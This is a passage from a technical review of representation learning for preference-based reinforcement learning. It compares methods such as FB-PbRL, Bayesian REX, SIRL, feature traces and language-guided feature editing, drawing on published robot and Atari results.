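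By Yang and colleagues' own derivation, z is the list of weights of a linear reward model on B, although they present this as preference learning without a reward model. So while B stays frozen, the search is the simplest form of the two-stage approach, with only 50 or 100 weights to learn from the labels. In practice they use the cosine instead of the dot product. Because the cosine lies between −1 and 1, the predicted probability never exceeds 88% with the loss as they write it. This doesn't directly harm the policy, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best.

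### Results with 2,000 labels

For each simulated body, the team pretrained on five million steps that an exploration algorithm had collected without rewards. A simulated teacher then compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments for each task. The table shows average returns over four tasks per body, out of a maximum of 1,000. The pretrained networks stay fixed in the "Search only" column, and the last column shows the results when they are also fine-tuned.

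| Body | Best of five other methods | Search only | Search and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass | 337 | 69 | 571 |

The paper prints 345 as the cheetah's average for the search alone, but the four scores behind it average 424.

These gains come partly from better reward features and partly from pretrained policies. FB-PbRL starts with a family of policies and only has to choose and refine one. The other methods have to learn a policy from the exploratory recordings after they receive the labels, which is hard whatever the reward. All five scored between 232 and 254 on the walker, which suggests a shared obstacle rather than five equally poor estimates of the reward.

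The team also trained an ordinary reward network on the 2,000 labels and used its output to fine-tune the same pretrained forward-backward model. This version scored 601 on the walker, 537 on the cheetah and 714 on the quadruped. It kept about two thirds of FB-PbRL's lead on the walker, nearly three quarters on the cheetah and two fifths on the quadruped. The contrastive search and fine-tuning account for the rest, although the two systems also trained for different lengths of time.

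In a preliminary test where the robot could collect new recordings, the method averaged 665 on the quadruped tasks, compared with 284 for the updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The same explanation may apply to this result.

### Fewer labels and missing recordings

The team also varied the number of labels, using a smaller pool of 400 segments with 25 steps each. On the quadruped, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's average return by only about 10%. With 200 labels, it still beat OPRL, the best of the other methods on the quadruped, trained with its full set of labels. OPRL may be limited by its policy learning, in which case more labels would not close the gap, so this result does not establish a tenfold saving. A fairer estimate would need a version of FB-PbRL with the same pretrained policies but untrained reward features, tested at several label counts.

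Shorter segments can also save human effort. On the walker, segments of 25 steps gave an average return of 776, about the same as the 763 for segments of 200 steps. With the shorter segments, a person would watch an eighth as much footage for each comparison.

Labels cannot make up for missing recordings. In the point mass task, a dot moves through four connected rooms, always starting at the top left. When the goal was in the bottom-right room, FB-PbRL scored 6 out of 1,000, even with fine-tuning and 2,000 labels. Yang and colleagues traced the failure to the recordings, which rarely include that room. When they used true rewards instead of preferences, the best of five pretrained methods scored 236 for the same goal.

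A common check did not reveal this problem. The team fitted the true reward for each goal as a weighted sum of the frozen features, and the bottom-right room had the lowest error of all 16 tasks, at 0.0004. They took the low errors as a sign of near-perfect recovery, but the reward is zero in almost all the recordings, so a model that always predicts zero would also have a very low average error.

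### Labels from people

People make more mistakes than most simulated teachers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites realistic error rates of 5% to 38% and a disagreement rate of about 25% between labellers. The mistake teacher's 10% is near the low end, yet it reduced REED's advantage on the four-legged robot. With 500 labels, REED raised the score from 0.56 to 1.10 when there were no mistakes, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 or 0.64, depending on the version, when 10% of the answers were wrong. On the walker, the gain was about as large with mistakes as without them.

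Rajaram and colleagues cope with wrong labels without label-free pretraining, by learning a representation from the preference labels themselves. They combine all the preferred segments into a single vector and reward behaviour that resembles it, so one wrong label has little influence. Their returns stayed stable up to an error rate of 20%, while those of some competing methods fell by as much as 73% on individual datasets. They did not compare their method with label-free pretraining.

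*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the broader idea that pretrained representations save labels. It uses representations from video models to infer labels for unlabelled pairs from a few labelled ones, and reports good results in simulation and on a real robot arm. Any bias in the video model can pass into the reward.

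Yang and colleagues also used existing human labels, with 100 comparisons for a simulated hand that turns a pen and 200 for an arm that presses a button. The table shows returns for the pen tasks and success rates for the button task. DPPO and LiRE are two of the five other methods in the earlier comparison.

| Task | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, recordings of people | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
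| Pen, recordings of a policy that imitates people | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Button | 50.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

FB-PbRL was clearly best in only one of the three tasks. The pen results are also hard to interpret, because people's answers contradicted the simulator's reward in 60% of comparisons for the first dataset and 55% for the second. Random answers would contradict it about half the time. Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise, but the people may have been judging something that the programmed reward leaves out. Either way, a system that followed their answers faithfully would not necessarily earn a high return in the simulator. For the pen tasks, the team also added a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which could produce good returns with little help from the labels. A better test would be to have the same people judge the trained policies.

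## Should the encoder be frozen before preferences are learned?

After pretraining, a designer can freeze the encoder or fine-tune it on the preference labels. In *joint training*, the encoder learns from the labels and the auxiliary tasks at the same time. Freezing prevents a few labels from overwriting features learned from many recordings, and it reduces the compute needed to calculate rewards. But if the encoder has discarded information that the preferences depend on, the labels can't restore it while the encoder is frozen. Experiments so far favour freezing when labels are very few and slow fine-tuning when there are more. They give little support for never training the encoder on preference labels.

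### Twelve ranked games and 64 weights

Bayesian REX takes the frozen design furthest. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and used it to learn five Atari games from 12 demonstrations each. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies, none of them very good. The system received a ranking of the 12 by game score but never saw the scores, which the team masked in the images. Ranking 12 demonstrations gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairwise preference labels.

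The encoder turns four consecutive greyscale frames into 64 numbers. The team trained it on five losses together. Four were self-supervised: inverse dynamics, forward dynamics, temporal distance and a variational autoencoder. The fifth was a ranking loss, for which the network received a snippet from each of two demonstrations and predicted which came from the better demonstration. Every head except the autoencoder's decoder had a single layer, to make the 64 numbers suitable for a weighted sum. The team then froze the encoder and used that sum, w · phi(s), as the reward.

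Most methods look for the single w that best fits the labels. A Bayesian method instead gives every possible w a probability, called the *posterior*, which is high if w explains the labels well:

P(w | labels) ∝ P(w) · Π exp(w · Φ_better) / (exp(w · Φ_better) + exp(w · Φ_worse))

Φ is the sum of phi(s) over a whole demonstration, P(w) is the probability of w before any labels, and the product runs over the 66 pairs. No simple formula describes this distribution, so the algorithm draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo:

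1. Start from a random w of length 1.
2. Change w slightly at random and rescale it to length 1.
3. Compare the posterior of the new w with that of the old one. If it is higher, accept the new w. If it is, say, a third as high, accept the new w with probability one third.
4. Record the current w and go back to step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

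Freezing the encoder makes step 3 fast, because the 12 sums Φ never change and the system can store them. Each new w then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications to get the returns of all the demonstrations. If the encoder could change, every frame would have to go through the network again at each step. With 1,000 frames per demonstration, 100,000 steps would take 1.2 billion passes instead of 12,000. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Earlier Bayesian methods had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each proposed reward, which for an Atari game takes more than ten hours on a powerful graphics card.

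Evaluating a policy takes just as little computation. The team ran the policy for 100 games, summed the features over each game, and averaged the sums into one list of 64 numbers. The dot product of that list with each sampled w is the policy's return under that plausible reward. The mean of these returns is the prediction, and the 5th percentile is a cautious estimate, since 95% of the sampled rewards give a higher return.

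Policies trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, they scored over 390.

### How uncertainty exposed a policy that does nothing

In Beam Rider, the player shoots at enemy ships. Brown and colleagues compared four policies of increasing skill with one that never presses a button. That last policy scores no points, but its game runs until the emulator stops it.

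| Policy | Predicted mean return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Judged by the mean, doing nothing looks almost twice as good as policy D. It earns only about 0.001 per step, against 0.019 for D, but it lasts 34 times as many steps. A system that compared 5th percentiles would pick D, because an idle step is slightly good under some sampled rewards and slightly bad under others, and these differences add up over a long game.

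The check was less reliable in other games. In Breakout, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 but had a 5th percentile of −370, while a policy that never released the ball scored 0 and had a 5th percentile of 1. This was probably because no demonstration had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the labels didn't show whether hitting them was good. In Seaquest, the 5th percentile for doing nothing was 842, compared with about 25 for the best trained policy. Nearly all the sampled rewards made the same mistake, so their agreement was not evidence that doing nothing was good.

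A little more feedback corrected both cases. The team added one game by each of the two Breakout policies to the ranking, and the 5th percentiles changed to 289 for the good policy and −13.5 for the idle one. In Seaquest, adding a single ranked segment of doing nothing lowered that behaviour's 5th percentile to −578. So the posterior can adapt quickly once the ranking includes an example of the relevant behaviour, but in Seaquest there was no sign in the posterior beforehand that such an example was needed.

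Episode length also distorted the system's predictions for human play. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several ways. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting had a predicted return of 83 and a true score of 0, while shooting only two columns of aliens had a predicted return of 56 and a true score of 315. The order became correct when the team compared only the first 600 steps of each game.

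### Self-supervision alone was not enough

Brown and colleagues also trained the encoder on the ranking loss alone and on the self-supervised losses alone, to see which losses were necessary. Each range below covers the scores of two policies, one trained on the mean of the sampled rewards and one on the most probable reward. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which policy.

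| Game | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised losses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,817–4,276 | 144–180 | 5,505–5,870 |
| Breakout | 390–410 | 360–367 | 391–393 |
| Enduro | 473–479 | 0 | 135–488 |
| Seaquest | 671–675 | 674–683 | 606–735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,396–1,482 | 391–396 | 961–1,119 |

The version with only self-supervised losses keeps representation learning strictly separate from preference learning, as label-free pretraining aims to do. It worked in Breakout and Seaquest but failed in Enduro, a racing game, and in Beam Rider it scored far below the average demonstration (686). Adding self-supervision to the ranking loss clearly improved results in Beam Rider but clearly worsened them in Space Invaders. In Enduro, the effect depended on which of the two rewards the policy trained on.

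These results count against strict separation, but the experiment tested it under unfavourable conditions. The encoder had no unlabelled recordings beyond the 12 ranked demonstrations, whereas the argument for label-free pretraining depends on having far more recordings than labels. Brown and colleagues suggest adding exploratory recordings.

The ranking loss also used many more comparisons, an advantage that has little to do with when the encoder is frozen. For most games it was applied to 60,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 steps long, which made it possible to learn which moments distinguish good play from bad. The frozen stage used only 66 pairs of complete demonstrations. Those pairs amount to a single ranking of 12 demonstrations, each represented by 64 numbers, and a weighted sum of 64 numbers can generally put 12 demonstrations in any order. The head could therefore fit the labels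 well even if the features had nothing to do with the score. A fairer test would train the head on the snippets too.

The table compares ways of training the encoder, but all three versions freeze it afterwards, so the table doesn't compare freezing with fine-tuning. The nearest unfrozen comparison is T-REX, an earlier method that trains the whole reward network on the ranking loss. With the same demonstrations, T-REX scored 3,336 in Beam Rider, 221 in Breakout, 587 in Enduro, 747 in Seaquest and 1,033 in Space Invaders. The frozen version with only the ranking loss scored higher in three games and lower in two. This is weak evidence that freezing itself does little harm, because the two systems also differ in other ways, such as how they scale the reward before training a policy.

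### What the uncertainty leaves out

Every reward that Bayesian REX samples uses the same encoder, phi. The posterior can therefore represent uncertainty about how much a feature matters, but not about whether the encoder has missed one.

A common shortcut shows this more exactly. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a bell curve around the best-fitting w. In a simplified version, the uncertainty about the difference in reward between two states is

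u = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), with H = Σ d_i d_iᵀ + λI

Here d is the difference between the two states' features, d_i is the feature difference in labelled pair i, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that reflects how large the weights could plausibly be. Zhu and colleagues suggest this formula, up to a constant factor, for choosing questions. It correctly flags pairs that differ in ways the labels have not covered.

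If the encoder has merged a full cup with an empty one, comparing them gives d = 0 and u = 0, so the model predicts with no uncertainty that the cups are equally good. A system that asks about its most uncertain pairs would never ask about this one, and a system that avoids uncertain behaviour would take no extra care. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the Laplace approximation to choose questions for people, with about 512 adjustable weights on top of a frozen language model, and the same limit applies there. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds assume good feature pretraining, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

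An *ensemble* of complete networks trained from different starting points also captures uncertainty about the features, since each network learns its own. Brown and colleagues tried this with five T-REX networks. In Seaquest, the ensemble rated doing nothing far below every other policy, which Bayesian REX had failed to do. But it also rated the weakest of the four trained policies as the best, and a policy trained on the ensemble's reward scored 0. They also tried *dropout*, which produces a range of predictions by switching off random weights in the last layer. It failed to flag the do-nothing policy in three of the five games.

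*RewardUQ* (2026) made a larger comparison of four ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models for chatbots. Two keep the language model frozen and use either a linear head with the Laplace approximation or an ensemble of small networks. The other two also train the language model, using either an ensemble of lightweight adapters or dropout. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes.

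Frozen methods did worse than methods that trained the model when both started from a general-purpose language model. They improved significantly when they started from a model that had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. The frozen linear head then scored highest in most settings, though not when the new labels came from the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. As in the Bayesian REX ablation, frozen features worked best for reward learning after preferences had already shaped them. Those preferences need not come from the person whose reward the system is learning. *RewardUQ* scored predictions on fixed comparisons and did not train policies on the rewards, so it doesn't show whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better behaviour.

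### Imitation learning gained little

Chen and colleagues tested pretraining and joint training more broadly in 2021, though for imitation, where a network learns to predict an expert's actions. Their ten tasks were three with simulated robots, four video games and three from a benchmark for robust imitation. The five auxiliary tasks were forward dynamics, inverse dynamics, a variational autoencoder, matching two views of an image with SimCLR, and matching each image to the next one with a contrastive loss. They either pretrained the encoder on one auxiliary task and then fine-tuned it, or trained it on that task and imitation together.

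The important comparison is with an imitation learner that trains on randomly altered images but has no auxiliary task. This *augmentation* is simple to add and often works well. The last two columns show the lowest and highest average scores among the five auxiliary tasks.

| Task | Imitation only | With augmentation | With pretraining | With joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 617 | 690 | 458 to 687 | 716 to 724 |
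| Arm, reaching | 452 | 874 | 774 to 907 | 889 to 912 |
| CoinRun, new levels | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 to 7.0 | 6.0 to 6.9 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | −3.0 to 15.6 | 3.3 to 10.9 |

No auxiliary task helped consistently. With every auxiliary task, joint training did better than augmentation on the cheetah and the arm but worse on Fruitbot. In a task where an agent moves a block to a corner, joint training with inverse dynamics lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.30, and the contrastive task lowered it to 0.02. Augmentation usually made a larger difference than any auxiliary task, although it hurt performance in a few cases, such as the spinning finger.

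Chen and colleagues suggest that the encoders kept what was visually prominent, while the right action often depends on a small visual detail. In photographs of birds and planes, the background and overall colour reveal a lot about the label. In the block-moving tasks, a few degrees of rotation can change the best action from left to right while barely changing the image. The SimCLR encoder that attended mainly to the background in CoinRun had the same problem.

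As with Bayesian REX, the amount of data limits what we can conclude from the results. For the robots and the video games, the encoder trained on the same demonstrations as the imitation learner. Only the three robust-imitation tasks added random recordings, which are easy to collect. Label-free pretraining is meant for situations where such extra data is available.

Because returns seem to depend on coarser features than actions do, the team guessed that reward learning would benefit more than imitation. They did not test this directly, and their closest evidence came from GAIL, an imitation method with a second network that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, much as a reward model scores behaviour. Pretraining with forward or inverse dynamics raised GAIL's score on CoinRun's training levels from 3.3 to about 5.9, but every kind of pretraining lowered its score on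 the cheetah task. Across all ten tasks, there was little overall change. As Chen and colleagues point out, the second network does not generally become a valid reward, so these results don't establish whether reward learning would benefit more.

REED has since reduced the number of labels needed for walking robots, which gives the guess some support, but Metcalf and colleagues did not compare reward learning with imitation on the same tasks. Whether the guess holds also depends on the reward. The fullness of a cup is harder to see than closeness to a coin, so a reward that depends on fullness is likely to have the same problem as imitation.

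### Fine-tuning slowly

Schwarzer and colleagues again used 26 Atari games to compare freezing and fine-tuning the encoder they had pretrained on all three of their tasks. As before, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means human-level play.

| Treatment of the encoder | Median score |
|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.343 |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned at the normal rate | 0.429 |
| Pretrained, then frozen | 0.499 |
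| Pretrained, then fine-tuned at a hundredth of the normal rate | 0.679 |

The first updates may damage the pretrained features, because the rest of the network (the head) is still untrained and its errors are a poor guide to which features the game needs. A low learning rate for the encoder gives the head time to learn first.

The best version also kept one auxiliary task, next-state prediction, during fine-tuning. Without it, the median fell to 0.452, although the mean hardly changed. Keeping all three tasks gave a median of only 0.397. An auxiliary task that is useful for pretraining can therefore hurt performance if it is kept during fine-tuning.

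These systems received a score after every step, which is far more feedback than a few hundred comparisons provide, so preference labels give less justification for changing the encoder. The Bayesian REX encoder has roughly 150,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, while the reward learned on top of the frozen encoder has 64. With so few labels, fine-tuning the encoder could easily fit them using a coincidental pattern in the film.

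The choice also depends on whether new data keep arriving. When Yang and Nachum trained policies on a fixed set of recordings, fine-tuning the encoder lowered performance slightly, and replacing pretraining with joint training lowered it drastically. When the simulated robots could collect new experience, joint training helped a great deal and fine-tuning helped for some of them. One explanation is that new experience exposes features that fitted the old data by accident. Preference learning can happen with or without new data. REED trains jointly while it gathers new recordings and labels, whereas a team with a fixed set of comparisons has no new data to correct such features.

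The most direct evidence that uses preference labels comes from *Context Matters*, in which Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) simulated a scene close to the running example. A robot arm carries a cup past a laptop and a stove, and how much the distance to the laptop matters depends on how full the cup is. As a baseline for their own method, they trained encoders on simulated preferences from one or more earlier tasks, then learned new rewards from further comparisons. Frozen encoders did about as well as fine-tuned ones with 5 to 10 new comparisons, but fine-tuning was better with more.

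The study's own method worked best with frozen features and a linear head. It learns each feature from questions about that feature, such as which of two states better respects the distance to the laptop. These features already accounted for how full the cup was, so fine-tuning had less to add. None of the study's encoders were trained on unlabelled recordings alone, so fine-tuning could start to help at a different number of labels after label-free pretraining.

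### Choosing an arrangement

A frozen encoder is the natural starting point when there are only a few dozen labels, and it also suits systems with many users. *PerSPL* (2026) runs each chatbot answer once through a frozen reward model and stores the resulting 4,096 numbers. It learns a small set of shared reward directions from existing users, then fits only a weight for each direction when a new user arrives. Fine-tuning the shared encoder on one person's labels would change the features that everyone else's weights were fitted to, and the system would have to recompute all the stored numbers.

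Fine-tuning is most justified when repeated comparisons show that the encoder has merged two states that people distinguish. Given the Atari results, it is sensible to use a low learning rate and continue training on next-state prediction. But the labels must contain enough examples of the missing concept. If only three comparisons involve a full cup, it would be safer to return to pretraining and add a task that requires information about the coffee, such as predicting the force on the wrist.

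Joint training makes most sense when the robot keeps collecting recordings and people keep answering questions about them. To estimate uncertainty as well, the system can train the encoder jointly for a while, freeze it, and sample rewards on the frozen features to choose the next questions. After the next round of joint training, it has to recompute the features and repeat the sampling, which took only minutes in Bayesian REX.

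Fine-tuning can also improve more than the reward features. It raised returns for all four simulated bodies in FB-PbRL, but Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the representations that define the policies as well as those that define the reward.

Accuracy on held-out labels is not enough to test any of these choices. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a linear head on frozen features from a vision-language model can be a strong reward model. However, higher accuracy on preference benchmarks did not always make a reward model better at picking the best of several image captions. Retraining the reward model on checked examples of the captioning model's own output made it better at picking captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. For the robot arm, a designer should therefore train a policy on each version of the reward and have people judge the resulting trips, with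 both full and empty cups.

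## Can people teach concepts without stating preferences?

Most auxiliary tasks treat the fullness of the cup and the colour of the wall alike, since both stay constant during a trip. People care about the cup and not the wall, but unlabelled recordings don't show this. Bobu and Peng point out that methods designed to avoid human supervision won't necessarily learn the concepts people use. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) gives an example from a small home robot. Head movements that express fear and excitement have very similar joint angles, so an autoencoder gives them similar representations, but people interpret them very differently.

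The alternative is to ask people about the concepts themselves, separately from what they prefer. This takes human time, as preference labels do, but the result can serve later users and tasks.

### Picking the two most similar trips

In SIRL (Bobu et al., 2023), a person watches three trajectories and picks the two most alike. The team chose this question because people are better at comparing similarities than at judging whether two things are similar in absolute terms. Each answer provides at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a preference.

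The encoder turns a whole trajectory into six numbers. Let d(A, B) = ‖phi(A) − phi(B)‖² be the squared distance between two trajectories' representations. If the person picks P₁ and P₂ and leaves out N, the loss is

loss = max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

This *triplet loss* is a form of contrastive learning in which a person chooses the negative. It is zero when the two items in the chosen pair are closer to each other than either is to N, by at least the margin α.

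Suppose trips A and B both carry a full cup, but A passes a white wall and B passes a green one. Trip C carries an empty cup past a white wall, and the arm moves the same way in all three. An encoder that records mainly the wall might give squared distances of 4 between A and B, 0.1 between A and C, and 4.1 between B and C. A person who thinks about spills picks A and B as the most similar pair. With a margin of 1, the loss is (4 − 0.1 + 1) + (4 − 4.1 + 1) = 5.8. It falls to zero if the encoder ignores the wall colour and places full and empty cups at a squared distance of 1. A single answer can therefore train the encoder both to represent whether the cup is full and to ignore the wall colour.

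### Results with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated environments. In GridRobot, the simpler one, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. Nineteen numbers describe each trajectory, and the simulated person cares about the distance to each object and the angle at which the robot holds the cup. JacoRobot, the harder one, uses the arm described earlier, with 2,037 numbers per trajectory and four features. The simulated person answered each similarity question by computing the four true features and picking the two closest trajectories.

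The team compared SIRL with four other encoders:

- a variational autoencoder, which used no human answers;
- an encoder trained on the preferences of one simulated person who weights all features equally;
- an encoder trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people, with a shared encoder and a separate head for each person;
- an untrained network with random weights.

SIRL and the preference-trained encoders received the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000. With 1,000 answers, 50 people each supplied only 20.

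*Feature prediction error* is the mean squared error of a linear probe that predicts the four true features. *Test preference accuracy* measures how well the encoder supports learning new rewards. For each of 20 new rewards, the team trained a small network on top of the encoder with 10 to 190 preference labels, then measured how often the network predicted the preferred trajectory in new pairs.

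With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL was best on both measures in both environments. In GridRobot, 100 answers were enough for accurate rewards. In JacoRobot, SIRL's encoder did no better than random with 100 answers, and it overtook the other methods only with 500 and 1,000.

The autoencoder did about as well as the preference-trained encoders in GridRobot but far worse in JacoRobot. The team suspects that reconstruction works poorly when there are many correlated inputs. Starting SIRL from the autoencoder's weights helped in GridRobot but hurt in JacoRobot once there were enough similarity answers to train from scratch.

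The untrained network often did better than encoders trained on preferences. Preference training can teach an encoder to favour a feature that merely correlated with somebody's choices, and the new reward then starts from a biased representation. An untrained network mixes its inputs arbitrarily, but it hasn't learned that bias.

SIRL's encoder was also the only one that worked better frozen. The others all did better when they were trained further on the preference labels. This fits the results for Bayesian REX and for features taught through direct questions, where freezing also worked well after the encoder had been trained with human judgments.

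These results are weaker evidence against label-free pretraining in general, because reconstruction was the only self-supervised method in the comparison. An encoder trained to predict the next state might have done better, since the arm's position and the cup's angle both affect what happens next.

### Ten people, two concepts

In the study with real people, ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm. The researchers had reduced the task to two features, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, and described both to the participants beforehand. Each participant then answered 100 preference questions based on a scenario, such as one in which the arm should stay high above the table to avoid smoke in the kitchen.

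An encoder trained on all 1,000 similarity answers had about half the feature prediction error of an untrained one. It also predicted people's preferences significantly better, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. When the team left out one person's similarity answers and tested the encoder on that person's preferences, accuracy was almost the same. People who never answer a similarity question can therefore benefit from other people's answers.

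The study didn't compare SIRL with any self-supervised encoder. The team chose the untrained network for comparison because it had been the strongest realistic competitor in simulation. Most participants had a technical background, and some said that the camera angle affected how similar trips looked.

Bobu and colleagues doubt that similarity answers are entirely free of preference. Some participants found it hard to weigh the two features against each other, and the researchers had "almost 'engineered'" what participants paid attention to by describing the features.

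Suppose trip A has a clearance of 4 and a tilt of 1, trip B has the same clearance but a tilt of 3, and trip C has the same tilt as A but a clearance of 2. Someone who cares mainly about clearance picks A and B as most alike, while someone who cares mainly about tilt picks A and C. The answer shows how much each feature matters to the person, but not whether they want more or less of it. Someone who wants the cup close to the laptop and someone who wants it far away would both pick A and B.

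If people share an encoder and most of those who answer never think about the coffee, their answers will train the encoder to merge full and empty cups. The few who do care will then be unable to teach a reward that depends on whether the cup is full. The simulation could not show this problem because the simulated person always used all four features.

### Learning from what people try out

Dennler and colleagues collected judgments without asking separate questions. They had 25 people design signals for a Kuri robot that fetches household items, by choosing a video, a sound and a head movement for each situation. Participants browsed up to 100 options at a time and tried the ones that looked interesting. On average, each person tried about 73 options and spent about nine seconds on each. The encoder learned from the same kind of triplet loss. Each triplet contained two options the person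 had tried and one they had ignored, or the reverse.

Another 42 people then ranked signals, and the team tested how well different encoders predicted the rankings. For videos and sounds, combining the browsing data with an autoencoder gave the highest accuracy. For head movements, no encoder was significantly better than an untrained one.

The team also measured how closely a linear reward's weights matched each person's weights as the number of comparisons grew to 100. The table averages this score over encoders with 8 to 128 outputs, and a higher score means a closer match.

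| Training | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Browsing | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Browsing and autoencoder | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Browsing and variational autoencoder | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Combining browsing data with a variational autoencoder worked better than using either alone for videos and sounds. This is the most direct evidence here that human judgments and self-supervision complement each other. The scores need some caution because each encoder had a different target. Dennler and colleagues defined a person's true weights as the encoder's representation of that person's favourite signal.

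Browsing also reflects preferences more than similarity answers do, because people tend to try what appeals to them. The loss pulls together the representations of any two options that a person ignored, even if they ignored one because it was too loud and the other because it was too sad.

### Demonstrating one concept at a time

People can also teach a named concept directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot starts with some known features. When a person pushes its arm away from a laptop and no known feature explains the push, the robot asks for *feature traces*. To give one, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

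A small network learns the feature from comparisons between states on the trace, using the Bradley-Terry model with the feature's value in place of the return. Every earlier state on a trace should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 39 states, the average in the robot experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, although they are far from independent. Further loss terms push all traces toward a common starting value and a common ending value.

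An expert could usually teach a feature, such as distance to the table, with ten traces. In three tasks with one missing feature, rewards built on ten traces were closer to the true reward than those a neural network learned from ten full demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more states. In a simulated study, 12 people taught three features with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, and rewards built on them were still better than those learned from expert demonstrations.

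A trace doesn't show whether being near the laptop is good or bad, so it separates concepts from values more cleanly than a similarity answer. But the person has to know which concept is missing and be able to vary only that concept. The study tested only features that the researchers had named, and all participants had a technical background. Bobu and colleagues expect abstract concepts such as comfort to be hard to teach. Fullness would also be awkward to teach, because moving the arm doesn't change it unless the coffee spills.

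The network also learned spurious correlations when trained on both positions and orientations, so the team had to train each feature on one or the other, even though the state had only 27 numbers. In a longer version of the work, Bobu and colleagues also let people teach all the features before giving demonstrations to combine them.

### When a concept matters only sometimes

Traces teach distance to the laptop as a fixed quantity, but people care more about that distance when the cup is full. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues handle this with *calibrated features*. A small network g takes an existing feature and the full state and produces an adjusted feature:

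phi′(s) = g(phi(s), s)

The network g learns from the comparisons described earlier, in which a person picks the state that better respects one feature or calls the two equal. If the stove is off, for instance, any distance from it is equally acceptable, so the network learns to give all those states the same value.

In simulation, the team used 100 such questions when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. The baseline encoders received the same number of preference labels from earlier tasks. On new tasks, calibrated features needed about a tenth as many preference labels to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten labels, they were up to 15% more accurate. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

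Asking people questions about features adds work that a label-free encoder doesn't require. If a person then gives 10 preference labels per task instead of 100, the labels saved don't outnumber 100 questions about a single feature until the second task.

In a study with 12 people, ratings of the learned features levelled off after about 50 questions per feature. Six participants had similar views on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from people, while the other six described five different variations. Asking whether the robot "respects" a distance includes part of the value judgment, so an encoder built from one group's answers may not suit everyone. The method also requires someone to supply the original features. With randomly chosen questions, it sometimes failed to learn that a feature didn't matter in a particular context.

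### Naming concepts in words

A language model can supply some concepts without any questions about them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, call their method ALGAE. It repeats four steps:

1. Plan the best trajectory under the current reward.
2. Show a language model this trajectory and the person's demonstration, and ask which missing feature explains the difference.
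3. Have the model write code that computes the feature.
4. Fit the weights to the demonstrations again.

On an arm task much like JacoRobot, the reward learned for keeping away from the laptop scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (the worst trajectory) to 1 (the best possible) when the robot had to reach new goals. People provided only a few demonstrations. In simulation, however, the algorithm determined when to stop by comparing trajectories on the true features, whereas a real user would have to judge when to stop.

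Adding features can also clutter the representation. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which edits the feature list after a typed correction. If someone writes "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", its language model can add distance to the laptop, broaden it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. In a grid task that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. In simulated arm tasks with five successive corrections, FLEX learned the reward after one or two, although it also used demonstrations to set the weights.

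Twelve people rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task and understanding what they meant. But the researchers had assigned them the preferences to express, so the study doesn't show how well people can name the concepts they themselves care about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that FLEX struggles with personal or unusual preferences, because it relies on the language model's common sense. People also often include a value along with a concept when they type a correction. FLEX doesn't use the value, so "stay even further away from the laptop" does not increase the weight on distance.

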